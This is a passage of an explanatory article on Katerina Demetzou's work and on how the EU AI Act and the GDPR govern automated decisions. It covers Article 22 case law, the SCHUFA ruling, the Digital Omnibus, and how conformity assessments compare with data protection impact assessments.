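# Katerina Demetzou on the EU AI Act, the GDPR and automated decision-making

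## Who Katerina Demetzou is, and the two laws at issue

Katerina Demetzou is a data protection lawyer and researcher who studies how European Union law treats risk, artificial intelligence and automated decisions about people. Her central claim is that data protection law already governs many AI systems, because they use information about people, and that the EU's newer AI Act adds duties. Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025) write in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* that the obligations of both laws may apply when an AI system processes personal data.

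The older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The newer is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. They overlap most visibly in automated decision-making (ADM), which means using automated processing to make or shape decisions about people, with or without a human involved. Examples include bank software that rejects a loan application and a program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter.

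### Career

Katerina Demetzou graduated in law from the National and Kapodistrian University of Athens in 2012 and took a master's degree in law and technology at Tilburg, in the Netherlands, in 2015, according to a Future of Privacy Forum staff profile. Before starting a doctorate, Demetzou also trained at two regulators, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority in Athens and the European Data Protection Supervisor in Brussels, which supervises the EU's own institutions and advises on new legislation.

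From 2016, Demetzou did doctoral research at Radboud University in Nijmegen under Mireille Hildebrandt. She studied the phrase "high risk" in Article 35 of the GDPR, which obliges an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it uses personal data in a way likely to pose such a risk to people's rights. In *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2019), she called high risk an "unclarified concept", and in a companion piece, *GDPR and the Concept of Risk* (2019), she looked for its meaning in the Regulation itself.

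Demetzou's PhD project ran past the 2024 end date originally given in Radboud University's *PhD research Katerina Demetzou*. The law faculty later scheduled the defence for 2 March 2026, according to *Risk to a Right under the GDPR*, a university notice with the same title as the thesis. The notice predates the defence and gives no result, so it does not establish that Demetzou now holds the degree.

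Alongside the doctorate, Demetzou worked for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. ITIF's speaker biography, *Katerina Demetzou*, gives the title of policy counsel for global privacy and lists a November 2022 webinar. By June 2023 the title was senior counsel. FPF's staff profile gives a third title, affiliated researcher, in the past tense. This is consistent with a note in the April 2025 guide, which states that Rovilos and Demetzou worked on the text "during their time at" FPF and that nothing in it represents the opinion of their current employers, which the note does not name.

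### The Future of Privacy Forum and its money

FPF is a non-profit headquartered in Washington. It coordinates offices and partners in Brussels, Singapore, Nairobi and New Delhi, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*, the profile of one of Demetzou's co-authors. Companies and foundations support it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Member levels benefits* lists the lowest membership tier at $15,000, open only to start-ups and non-profits. Members who pay $35,000 get a seat on the advisory board. Those who pay $100,000 or more can consult FPF staff on internal programmes or product reviews, and FPF's leaders offer them "strategic guidance" on policy questions.

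Future of Privacy Forum's *Advisory Board* lists privacy executives from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI alongside academics such as Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron. FPF says advisers serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse its positions. Future of Privacy Forum (2022) writes that it "maintains complete control over projects and priorities", including written reports, and that it is not the policy voice of any group of companies.

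That is how FPF describes itself. Many of its supporters must comply with the GDPR, the AI Act or both, so they have a stake in how lawyers interpret them. The commercial tie is closer for the conformity assessment guides, which FPF produced with OneTrust, a company that sells compliance software and has an executive on the advisory board. None of this shows that a supporter changed anything in Demetzou's work, and most of its legal claims rest on statutes and rulings that readers can check.

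### Who wrote what

FPF published several works on automated decisions and the AI Act within about three years, and people easily credit them to the wrong authors.

- **The case-law report of May 2022** is the work of Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who also presented it in slides, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*. It covers more than 70 cases: 19 court rulings, and over 50 decisions, opinions and pieces of guidance from data protection authorities (DPAs), the independent public bodies that enforce the GDPR. Demetzou is not one of its authors.
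- **The journal article of July 2023** is Demetzou's, with both of those colleagues. Demetzou, Zanfir-Fortuna and Vale (2023), in *The thin red line*, draw lessons from case law on automated decisions for data protection law worldwide.
- **The conformity assessment guides** came out in 2023 and, in an updated edition, in April 2025. Andreea Serban, Vasileios Rovilos and Demetzou wrote the update.
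- **An analysis of November 2022**, Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, compares the GDPR with the AI Act as the Commission first proposed it. Barros Vale presented its argument at a Brussels roundtable that month, as Michelakaki, in *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay*, records. Nothing links it to Demetzou.

The 2023 article won its three authors a prize in the articles category, according to the Council of Europe's *Congratulations to the winners of Stefano Rodotà Data Protection Award 2023*. The award received 31 applications across all categories. The jury came from the committee for Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty.

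### The GDPR and Article 22

The GDPR regulates the processing of personal data, which means almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable living person. Its duties fall mainly on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use the data. A "processor", which handles data on a controller's behalf, has fewer duties. The law can also apply to companies outside Europe. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater, as *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) noted when the law was new.

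Most of the Regulation applies whether or not any decision is automated. A controller needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, before it processes personal data. It must also be fair and open about how it uses the data, give people access to their data on request, take special care with sensitive categories such as health or religion, and carry out a DPIA in risky cases. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, the Future of Privacy Forum's announcement of the 2022 report, lists these rules among the safeguards for people who face automated decisions.

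Article 22, which lawyers sometimes call the Kafka provision, is the only provision that explicitly addresses such decisions. Its first paragraph gives people a "right" not to face decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which here means the automated evaluation of personal traits, such as finances, health or performance at work.

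*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks the rule into four conditions, all of which must hold: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on the processing, the processing must be automated, and the effect must be legal or similarly significant. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

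The second paragraph lifts the restriction in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into, or performing, a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The third paragraph still requires a controller that relies on contract or consent to protect people, at least by letting them have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The fourth paragraph sets a stricter test for decisions that use sensitive data. Separate articles on transparency require the controller to disclose that it makes such decisions and to provide "meaningful information" about the logic behind them.

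Two words in the first paragraph of Article 22, "right" and "solely", have caused much of the argument. If the article gave people only a right, a controller could let software decide until somebody objected. According to Future of Privacy Forum, DPAs have instead read it as a prohibition, so the controller needs one of the three exceptions before it starts. "Solely" matters because much automated decision-making supplements human judgment, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that such systems appear to escape the ban. The 2023 article examines how much protection the rest of the GDPR gives in those cases.

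### The AI Act and its risk classes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties concern AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A system can meet that definition without processing personal data.

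Here too the law divides duties between two main roles. The "provider" develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The "deployer", called the "user" in the 2021 draft and in older commentary, uses the system under its own authority. A provider in California falls under the Act if it sells into the EU or people in the EU use its system's output. The Act doesn't cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems built only for scientific research. It also places no duties on individuals who use AI in their private lives.

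How strict the rules are depends on what the system is for. Serban and colleagues picture the classes as a pyramid:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses outright. Social scoring is one.
- **High risk.** Providers may market these systems, recruitment tools and medical devices among them, only if they meet a set of requirements.
- **Limited risk.** Chatbots and deepfakes carry duties of transparency, so that people know what they are dealing with.
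- **Minimal risk.** The Act places no restrictions on the rest.

Providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie today's chatbots, have separate duties outside the risk pyramid. They have additional duties if their models pose "systemic risk."

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a machine, or a safety component of one. Or it may serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, access to education or checks on people's creditworthiness. The provider must then manage risks, govern its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, give deployers usable information, design for human oversight, and reach adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The process of demonstrating all this is called a conformity assessment.

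Under the 2024 text, the bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Most of the other rules, including the duties for Annex III systems, were to follow on 2 August 2026, and the rules for safety components of products on 2 August 2027.

### Two treaty bases, and one loan application

Every EU law needs a basis in the treaties, and the choice of basis partly reflects how legislators saw the law's purpose. The GDPR rests on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the EU to make rules protecting people whose data others process. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the single market, and secondarily on Article 16.

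Future of Privacy Forum took the shared article as a sign that the AI Act would, at least to some extent, complement the GDPR's protections. The inference is fair but weak, because the final Act's preamble ties Article 16 to only a few police uses of AI, such as remote biometric identification, and most of the high-risk rules rest on Article 114 alone. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, distinguishes the two laws more sharply in *EU digital laws mapping the interplays EU AI Act* (2026). It describes the AI Act as a product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR enshrines fundamental rights directly.

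Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company to assess loan applications. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller when it scores its customers. If the company trained the system on personal data, it was probably a controller at that stage, and it may become the bank's processor if it maintains the system on the bank's instructions.

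If the software rejects applicants by itself, Article 22 applies and the bank needs one of the three exceptions. If a loan officer with real authority weighs the score against other evidence and then decides, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply, but the bank must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. The AI Act's high-risk duties are the same in both cases because they depend on the system's purpose, not on who makes the final decision.

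The AI Act and the GDPR each cover systems that the other does not. A system that predicts faults in a power grid may be high-risk AI under the Act even if it uses no personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to a simple spreadsheet rule that cuts off someone's benefits, even though the rule may not be AI as the Act defines it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws to cut the cost of compliance for business (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states' governments agreed their position on the data protection part on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Commission's proposal would change Article 22 so that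 a controller could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the same decision, according to the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*.

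## How far the GDPR already protects people from automated decisions

In *The Thin Red Line*, Demetzou and colleagues asked how far data protection law protects people from automated decisions, including those where software ranks, flags or scores a person and a staff member then acts on the result.

"The Thin Red Line …" concludes that the GDPR already gives people a good deal of protection from automated decisions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Paper, “The Thin Red Line …,” Receives the Council of Europe’s 2023* (2023). Its first part examines how European data protection authorities have enforced the GDPR against such decisions. When a system did not meet the high threshold of Article 22, the authorities still acted, using the GDPR's other principles, rights and duties.

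The second part compares the general data protection laws of Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, China and South Africa. All six cover automated processing of personal data whether or not a human takes part, and all six have strong transparency and fairness requirements. All except Colombia's also have a specific provision on automated decisions. Colombia is the most telling example because its law protects people without any equivalent of Article 22. The comparison shows only which duties exist in law, and the article's evidence that regulators enforce such duties comes from Europe.

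The authors wrote while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, to show lawmakers that the GDPR already applied to AI systems that process personal data. Demetzou and Barros Vale presented the article in Strasbourg on 16 June 2023, when the three authors received the Stefano Rodotà Award. Zanfir-Fortuna made a stronger claim that day, that existing data protection duties are more pressing than possible future AI laws because they apply immediately to today's systems. This view was Zanfir-Fortuna's own, as Demetzou's quoted remark only thanked the committee.

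### The case-law report of 2022

Two of the three authors had already collected European cases for FPF's May 2022 report. According to the report's introduction, reprinted by ComplexDiscovery, the cases come from 18 countries of the European Economic Area, the UK and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and run to April 2022. A French law of the late 1970s and the EU's 1995 data protection directive both contained rules similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. Regulators seldom enforced such rules until the GDPR took effect.

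Several of the cases show that other parts of the GDPR can also protect people. A court in Marseille annulled two trials of facial recognition at school entrances because the students could not freely consent and badge checks would have been less intrusive. The Dutch DPA found that a government system for detecting childcare benefits fraud breached the principle of fairness because it took into account whether parents had dual nationality. Neither outcome depended on whether a human made the final decision.

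The report also describes how courts and DPAs decide whether Article 22 applies. To judge whether a decision is "solely" automated, they look at whether staff have the authority and competence to change the outcome and how the organisation trains them, as Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna explain. To judge whether the effect is significant, they consider how long it lasts, whether the system uses sensitive data and whether the person loses income.

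The collection draws on public documents, and a harmful system appears in it only if somebody complained or a regulator looked into it. It therefore shows that DPAs can use the GDPR against many kinds of system, but not how often they do.

### Delivery riders and drivers

In the summer of 2021 the Italian DPA fined two food delivery companies, Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo's Italian arm €2.5 million. Both used algorithms to manage riders and distribute work. The DPA applied Article 22 together with other rules. Among other things, it faulted the companies for not checking whether their automated decisions, and the data behind them, were accurate. Future of Privacy Forum points out that Article 22(3) does not explicitly require such checks, so the DPA interpreted the safeguards more broadly than their wording.

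The DPA also relied on labour law, according to the 2022 report's chapter *ADM and the GDPR Case-Law in Specific Scenarios*. It treated Deliveroo's riders as being in an employment relationship. Italian law forbids platforms to reduce workers' opportunities because they refused jobs. Deliveroo's algorithm had that effect, so the DPA found that the company had also breached the GDPR's principle of lawfulness. A labour court in Bologna had already ruled against the company in December 2020. Deliveroo's ranking algorithm, "Frank", took points from riders who missed a booked shift, whether they were ill, on strike or did not want to work. The court found this discriminatory without deciding whether Article 22 applied.

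The Amsterdam cases concerned drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola who wanted to know how the companies' software treated them. In March 2021 the District Court found that Article 22 did not apply to most of the practices at issue. It accepted that Uber's staff had investigated suspected fraud before the company closed drivers' accounts, and it found that the automatic matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough. The court found that Article 22 did apply to Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay.

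The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of this in April 2023. It held that Article 22 covered Uber's allocation of rides, its pricing, its driver ratings and its closure of accounts for suspected fraud. Uber had not shown that its staff's review of the closures was much more than a formality. The companies therefore owed the drivers information about the logic involved. The two courts differed largely over how much real work the humans had done and how much the decisions affected drivers.

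The Dutch DPA later imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber over automated decisions about drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French regulator, had received a complaint in 2020 from a human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the system ran between 2018 and 2022, temporarily deactivating drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removing those with persistently low ratings. The DPA found that no human took part in these decisions.

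Uber disputes this. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company plans to appeal and maintains that its policies include human reviews. The fine would be the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. If the fine survives the appeal, it will be hard to argue that companies can safely ignore Article 22.

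### An online exam and a bank's phone calls

During the pandemic a Portuguese university monitored students' online exams with software that looked for unusual behaviour and gave each student a score for suspected cheating. Because a member of staff made the final decision, the system formally fell outside Article 22.

Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues explain in *From data subjects to data suspects* that the Portuguese DPA was doubtful because the university had given teachers no instructions on how to use the results, and nobody had told them which parameters the algorithm used to flag a student. A teacher who received an alert had little basis for disagreeing with it. The Italian DPA examined a similar tool at another university and concluded that Article 22 did not apply, because the process was not fully automated.

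Future of Privacy Forum concludes that a human with the power to decide is not enough, and that staff need training or clear instructions on when to follow the software. The AI Act doesn't solve this, since it requires providers to make human oversight possible but leaves the user to organise it. The conclusion is sensible, but the Portuguese decision is a weak precedent for it, because the DPA expressed doubt about the human role without analysing Article 22. The breaches it found were of the general principles of lawfulness, fairness and transparency, purpose limitation, and data minimisation. Students had no real choice about consenting, and the university had not assessed whether such extensive monitoring was necessary.

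The Hungarian case, from February 2022, concerned a bank that used AI to analyse recordings of customers' calls, estimate their emotions and put the most upset callers first in line for a call back. The DPA did not assess the system under Article 22. It concluded early on that the system made no direct decisions, because its results only informed what employees did next. It still found that the bank had breached the principles of lawfulness, transparency and purpose limitation, its duties to inform customers, their right to object, and the rules on accountability and data protection by design. According to the 2022 report's *Conclusion*, the DPA fined the bank more than €650,000 and gave it 60 days to comply.

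This is the clearest support for the claim Demetzou and her co-authors made a year later. The bank could show that its software made no decisions, but that was not a sufficient defence.

### The SCHUFA judgment

On 7 December 2023, five months after the article appeared, the Court of Justice ruled for the first time on what counts as an automated decision under Article 22. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay loans by comparing them with others with similar characteristics, and sells the resulting scores to lenders.

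A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

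In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges worked through three conditions:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include a calculation of somebody's creditworthiness.
2. **It must be based solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated.
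3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

The score was therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court gave no percentage or other test for how strong the reliance must be. Elsewhere in the judgment, it referred to a score that plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

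The judges also wanted to close a gap that arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind her score. She could ask the bank, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

An agency in SCHUFA's position may therefore produce such scores only if one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German law could authorise the scoring, and seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to check whether it was.

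The ruling confirms that Article 22 is a prohibition, as DPAs had said, and applies without a person having to invoke it. It also confirms that a controller meeting one of the exceptions must still comply with the GDPR's general principles and have a legal ground for the processing. Both points matter to the article's argument. The Court did not test the article's main claim, which is about systems outside Article 22, because it held that Article 22 covers SCHUFA's scoring.

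The SCHUFA judgment widened what counts as an automated decision. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held that a score was not an automated decision if a human used it as the basis for a final decision, and the 2022 report found similar remarks from the Spanish DPA. In November 2022, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that courts and DPAs had generally not treated predictions and recommendations as fully automated decisions. Since SCHUFA, a company that supplies a prediction cannot avoid Article 22 merely because a human makes the final decision. Some people who previously had only the GDPR's general protections can now use the stronger rights attached to Article 22.

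How many people the GDPR already protects depends on how broadly courts read the judgment. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* sums up one result as "Preparatory acts can be decisions". Boardman and Lölfing, two data protection lawyers, read the ruling narrowly, and its wording gives them good support. The Court's answer covers credit agencies that pass a score to a third party. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection because three parties were involved, and it relied on a finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals. If an employer ranks job applicants with its own software and a recruiter then reviews them properly, no such gap exists, because the applicants can ask the employer for all the information.

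The Court's definition of "decision" is not specific to credit, which is a difficulty for the narrow reading. A company that screens tenants or job applicants for others could produce the same gap in protection, and it is hard to see why the people affected should have fewer rights. The narrow reading is more convincing where one organisation both scores and decides, though that organisation must still show that its staff really make the decisions.

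### What people can find out

SCHUFA established who owes an explanation, but not what the explanation must contain. An Austrian court had already referred that question to the Court of Justice in February 2022, and the Court answered it on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know why.

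The Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the controller actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that they would have passed with a higher income or one fewer unpaid bill.

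A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret can no longer decide by itself to withhold the explanation, as SCHUFA had tried to do with OQ. The controller must give the disputed information to the DPA or the court, which then weighs the controller's interests against the person's.

The right still depends largely on Article 22. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found in 2022 that most courts and DPAs required this detailed information only for decisions the article covers. An Austrian ruling on marketing scores was an exception.

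### The case against relying on the rest of the GDPR

Palmiotto, a legal scholar, objects to the way both the GDPR and the AI Act classify automated decisions. Automated systems often assist officials and employees without replacing them, and they do so in many ways. A law that classifies decisions by whether they are automated will miss most of this variety. Palmiotto would add a taxonomy of systems to the existing rules so that lawyers could work out which fundamental rights each kind of system puts at risk.

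Demetzou and her co-authors could reply that this is why the general rules matter. They apply to systems that assist with decisions as well as those that make them, and the Hungarian bank was fined under them. But outside Article 22, as Future of Privacy Forum acknowledges, a controller has no duty to provide human intervention or a way to contest the decision. A DPA may fine a company for using data unfairly, and a court may award damages for a breach, but neither necessarily gives an applicant a new decision on a loan or a job.

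The article is right that people still have protection when Article 22 doesn't apply, and the European cases support this. But Article 22 still matters. The drivers in Amsterdam fought over its scope for two years because it gave them access to information they could not otherwise be sure of getting.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The Digital Omnibus would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22, which now state a right and then list three exceptions to it. The new wording would permit solely automated decisions only in those three cases. Since the Court already treats the article as a prohibition, that part of the change may make little practical difference.

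The change to the contract exception matters more. At present a customer can argue that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have assessed the application. The proposal would rule out that argument. Supporters can fairly say that under the strict reading the exception would almost never apply, since a human could in principle make nearly any decision. However, the change would also make it easier for a lender to remove people from the process. Customers would keep their right to ask for human intervention afterwards, but it would help only those who know about it and use it.

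Companies may still have to use relevant data under the proposal. In 2019 the Finnish DPA ordered a credit company to stop automatically rejecting applicants above an age limit. The DPA reasoned that age alone did not show whether applicants could pay, so the company could not rely on the contract exception without also considering their finances. This reasoning does not depend on whether a human was available.

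CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) examines whether the wider package can support innovation and still respect fundamental rights. In White's account, the main points of the member states' October position are keeping the existing definition of personal data, streamlining the rules for AI training and modernising those for third-party cookies. The current Article 22, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA, applies until the member states and the European Parliament agree on a text and it takes effect.

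## Whether AI Act checks and GDPR risk assessments overlap

The GDPR's general duties, which protect people even when Article 22 does not apply, include a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any decision is made. The AI Act adds a conformity assessment. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants may have to deal with both, and each depends on an idea of high risk.

### What "high risk" means in the GDPR

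The GDPR requires a DPIA for "high risk" processing but doesn't define the phrase. Recital 75, reprinted in the Weizenbaum Institute's *The Concept of “Risk” in the GDPR*, lists harms that may follow from processing, such as discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation. Under Recital 76, the controller should consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing to judge how likely and how severe the harm is. Neither recital gives a threshold for high risk.

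Article 35 of the GDPR names three cases that always require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). One is the systematic and extensive evaluation of people, based on automated processing, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, this provision is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank may therefore have to carry out a DPIA even if its loan officers make every final decision.

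The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities (DPAs), issued guidelines with criteria for high-risk processing. The criteria include scoring people and making automated decisions with significant effects, according to RPC's *Article 29 Working Party adopts guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessments*. National DPAs must also publish lists of processing that requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). IAPP's *What requires a DPIA?* reports that 22 of them submitted drafts to the European Data Protection Board, which gave an opinion on each.

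In 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Demetzou examined the meaning of risk in the GDPR, including the role the concept plays and how wide a scope the legislature gave it. She argued that technologies such as AI affect how we should understand risk in data protection, because they are complex, behave with some autonomy, and process and generate vast amounts of personal data.

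*What could possibly go wrong?* (2024) found plenty of theory about risk in data protection law but very few attempts to list the risks. The AI Act has a similar gap. Its legislators sorted systems into risk classes in advance, but providers and deployers must still assess risks when they classify their systems and comply with the requirements. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in either the Act's 2021 impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines.

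### The conformity assessment and the DPIA compared

In August 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, FPF published a comparison of the two assessments, Future of Privacy Forum's *Introduction to the Conformity Assessment under the draft EU AI Act*. The post credits Lee Matheson and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna as editors and contributors and gives no separate author, but later academic work cites it as Demetzou's. It compares the assessments on five points:

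| | Conformity assessment | DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The Act classes the system as high-risk, whether or not it uses personal data | The controller finds that its use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk |
| **Responsible body** | Usually the provider | The controller |
| **Object** | How the provider designed and developed the system | The processing operation, including whether it is necessary and proportionate |
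| **Content** | Whether the system meets requirements fixed by law | The risks to people, their likelihood and severity, and measures to reduce them |
| **Aim** | To guarantee that the safeguards required by law are in place | To hold the controller accountable and protect people's rights |

On this account, a provider checks its system against safeguards that legislators have already chosen, whereas a controller has to work out the risks and choose the safeguards itself. This contrast is useful but slightly overstated, because the post's list of requirements omits the risk management system, which was already in Article 9 of the draft and comes first in the later guides. That part of a conformity assessment looks much like a DPIA, since the provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, decide what to do about them, and judge whether the remaining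 risk is acceptable.

The Future of Privacy Forum expected that the deployer of a high-risk system would often be the GDPR controller, while the provider would more often be a processor, which does not have to carry out a DPIA. The AI Act would require the provider to check its data for bias and accuracy even where the GDPR did not, and the deployer could then use the results in its own DPIA.

### The four steps of the guides, and the new dates

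Demetzou and Rovilos (2023), in *Conformity Assessments Under the proposed EU AI Act*, set out the process in four steps, which the 2025 update keeps:

1. **Find out whether the duty applies.** The organisation checks whether it has an AI system covered by the Act, whether the system is high-risk, and whether it is the responsible body, normally the provider.
2. **Do it at the right time.** The provider must finish before the system goes on the EU market or into use, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that a system makes as it learns don't count if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.
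3. **Establish who does the assessing.** Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, credit scoring included. Some biometric systems need an independent "notified body", and products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own safety laws.
4. **Check every requirement.** The provider goes through all seven requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity.

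A provider that passes its own assessment signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and puts the CE mark on the system. The provider must then monitor the system for as long as it is in use.

Several rules changed between the draft and the final Act. The Commission's 2021 text defined AI by a list of techniques, including statistical approaches, while the final definition depends on whether a system infers how to generate its outputs. The draft also required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Serban and colleagues describe the final requirement as data that is appropriately vetted for errors and as complete as possible.

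The exemption for harmless Annex III systems took longer to settle. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament wanted providers to notify the national authority, with reasons, that their system posed no significant risk. Under the final Act, the provider itself judges whether its system poses a significant risk and documents that assessment. A system can qualify for the exemption if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company that sells our bank its scoring software could not use this exemption, because Article 6(3) treats any Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk.

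The guides' timetables are out of date. The 2023 edition gave late 2025 as the expected date for the Act to apply. The 2025 edition gives 2 August 2026 for most high-risk duties, as does the accompanying announcement, Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF and OneTrust publish the Updated Guide on Conformity Assessments*. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those used in credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery do not apply until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

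The AI Omnibus belongs to the same package as the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR, but those changes are still under negotiation. The postponement does not change the duty to carry out a DPIA. Until December 2027, the DPIA is the main assessment the law requires of a bank that uses AI to score applicants.

### A bank buys a credit-scoring system

Suppose the software company in the earlier loan example starts selling its system in January 2028, and the bank buys it and runs it on its own computers.

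As the provider, the software company carries out the conformity assessment, and no outside body has to approve the result before the sale. If the company trained the system on the records of real borrowers, it may also have to carry out a DPIA for the training. The 2023 edition of the guide makes clear that a provider that is also a controller must carry out both assessments only if the conditions for a DPIA are met. The 2025 guide can give the impression that every such provider must do both.

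The company's declaration of conformity must state that the system complies with the GDPR if the system processes personal data. Serban and colleagues think that a DPIA, where the law requires one, is likely to be part of this declaration. The statement has limited value for the bank, because the company can vouch for how it built the system but doesn't control which customers the bank scores or what the bank does with the results.

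The bank, as controller, has to carry out a DPIA before it starts scoring, and Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires it, as deployer, to use the provider's information when it does so. The provider's instructions for use should cover:

- the system's intended purpose and its level of accuracy;
- how it performs on the groups of people it will be used on;
- known circumstances, including misuse, that could put people's rights at risk;
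- what input data it needs, and how staff should interpret its output;
- the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs.

This information would be hard for a bank to produce by itself, but it leaves out much of what a DPIA must cover. The bank still has to decide whether it needs all the data it feeds into the system, whether a less intrusive method would work as well, what it tells applicants and how long it keeps their data. The logs may themselves be personal data, and the Act requires providers to keep those they control for at least six months. The full technical documentation is for the authorities, so a bank that wants more than the provider's instructions would be wise to ask for it in the contract.

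A company often can't tell whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without data on ethnicity, which has special protection under the GDPR. Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the data and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The AI Omnibus extends the legal basis for some of this work, according to Orrick.

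The bank must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 of the AI Act requires from some deployers before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Where the DPIA already covers a point, the new assessment only has to complement it.

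*ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that both assessments can follow the same process, in which the organisation establishes whether it needs an assessment, carries it out and then decides whether to go ahead. It would therefore make sense for a bank to do them together.

The bank itself becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it in a way not foreseen in the original assessment. It must then carry out its own conformity assessment.

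### Why an oversight tool does not take the bank outside Article 22

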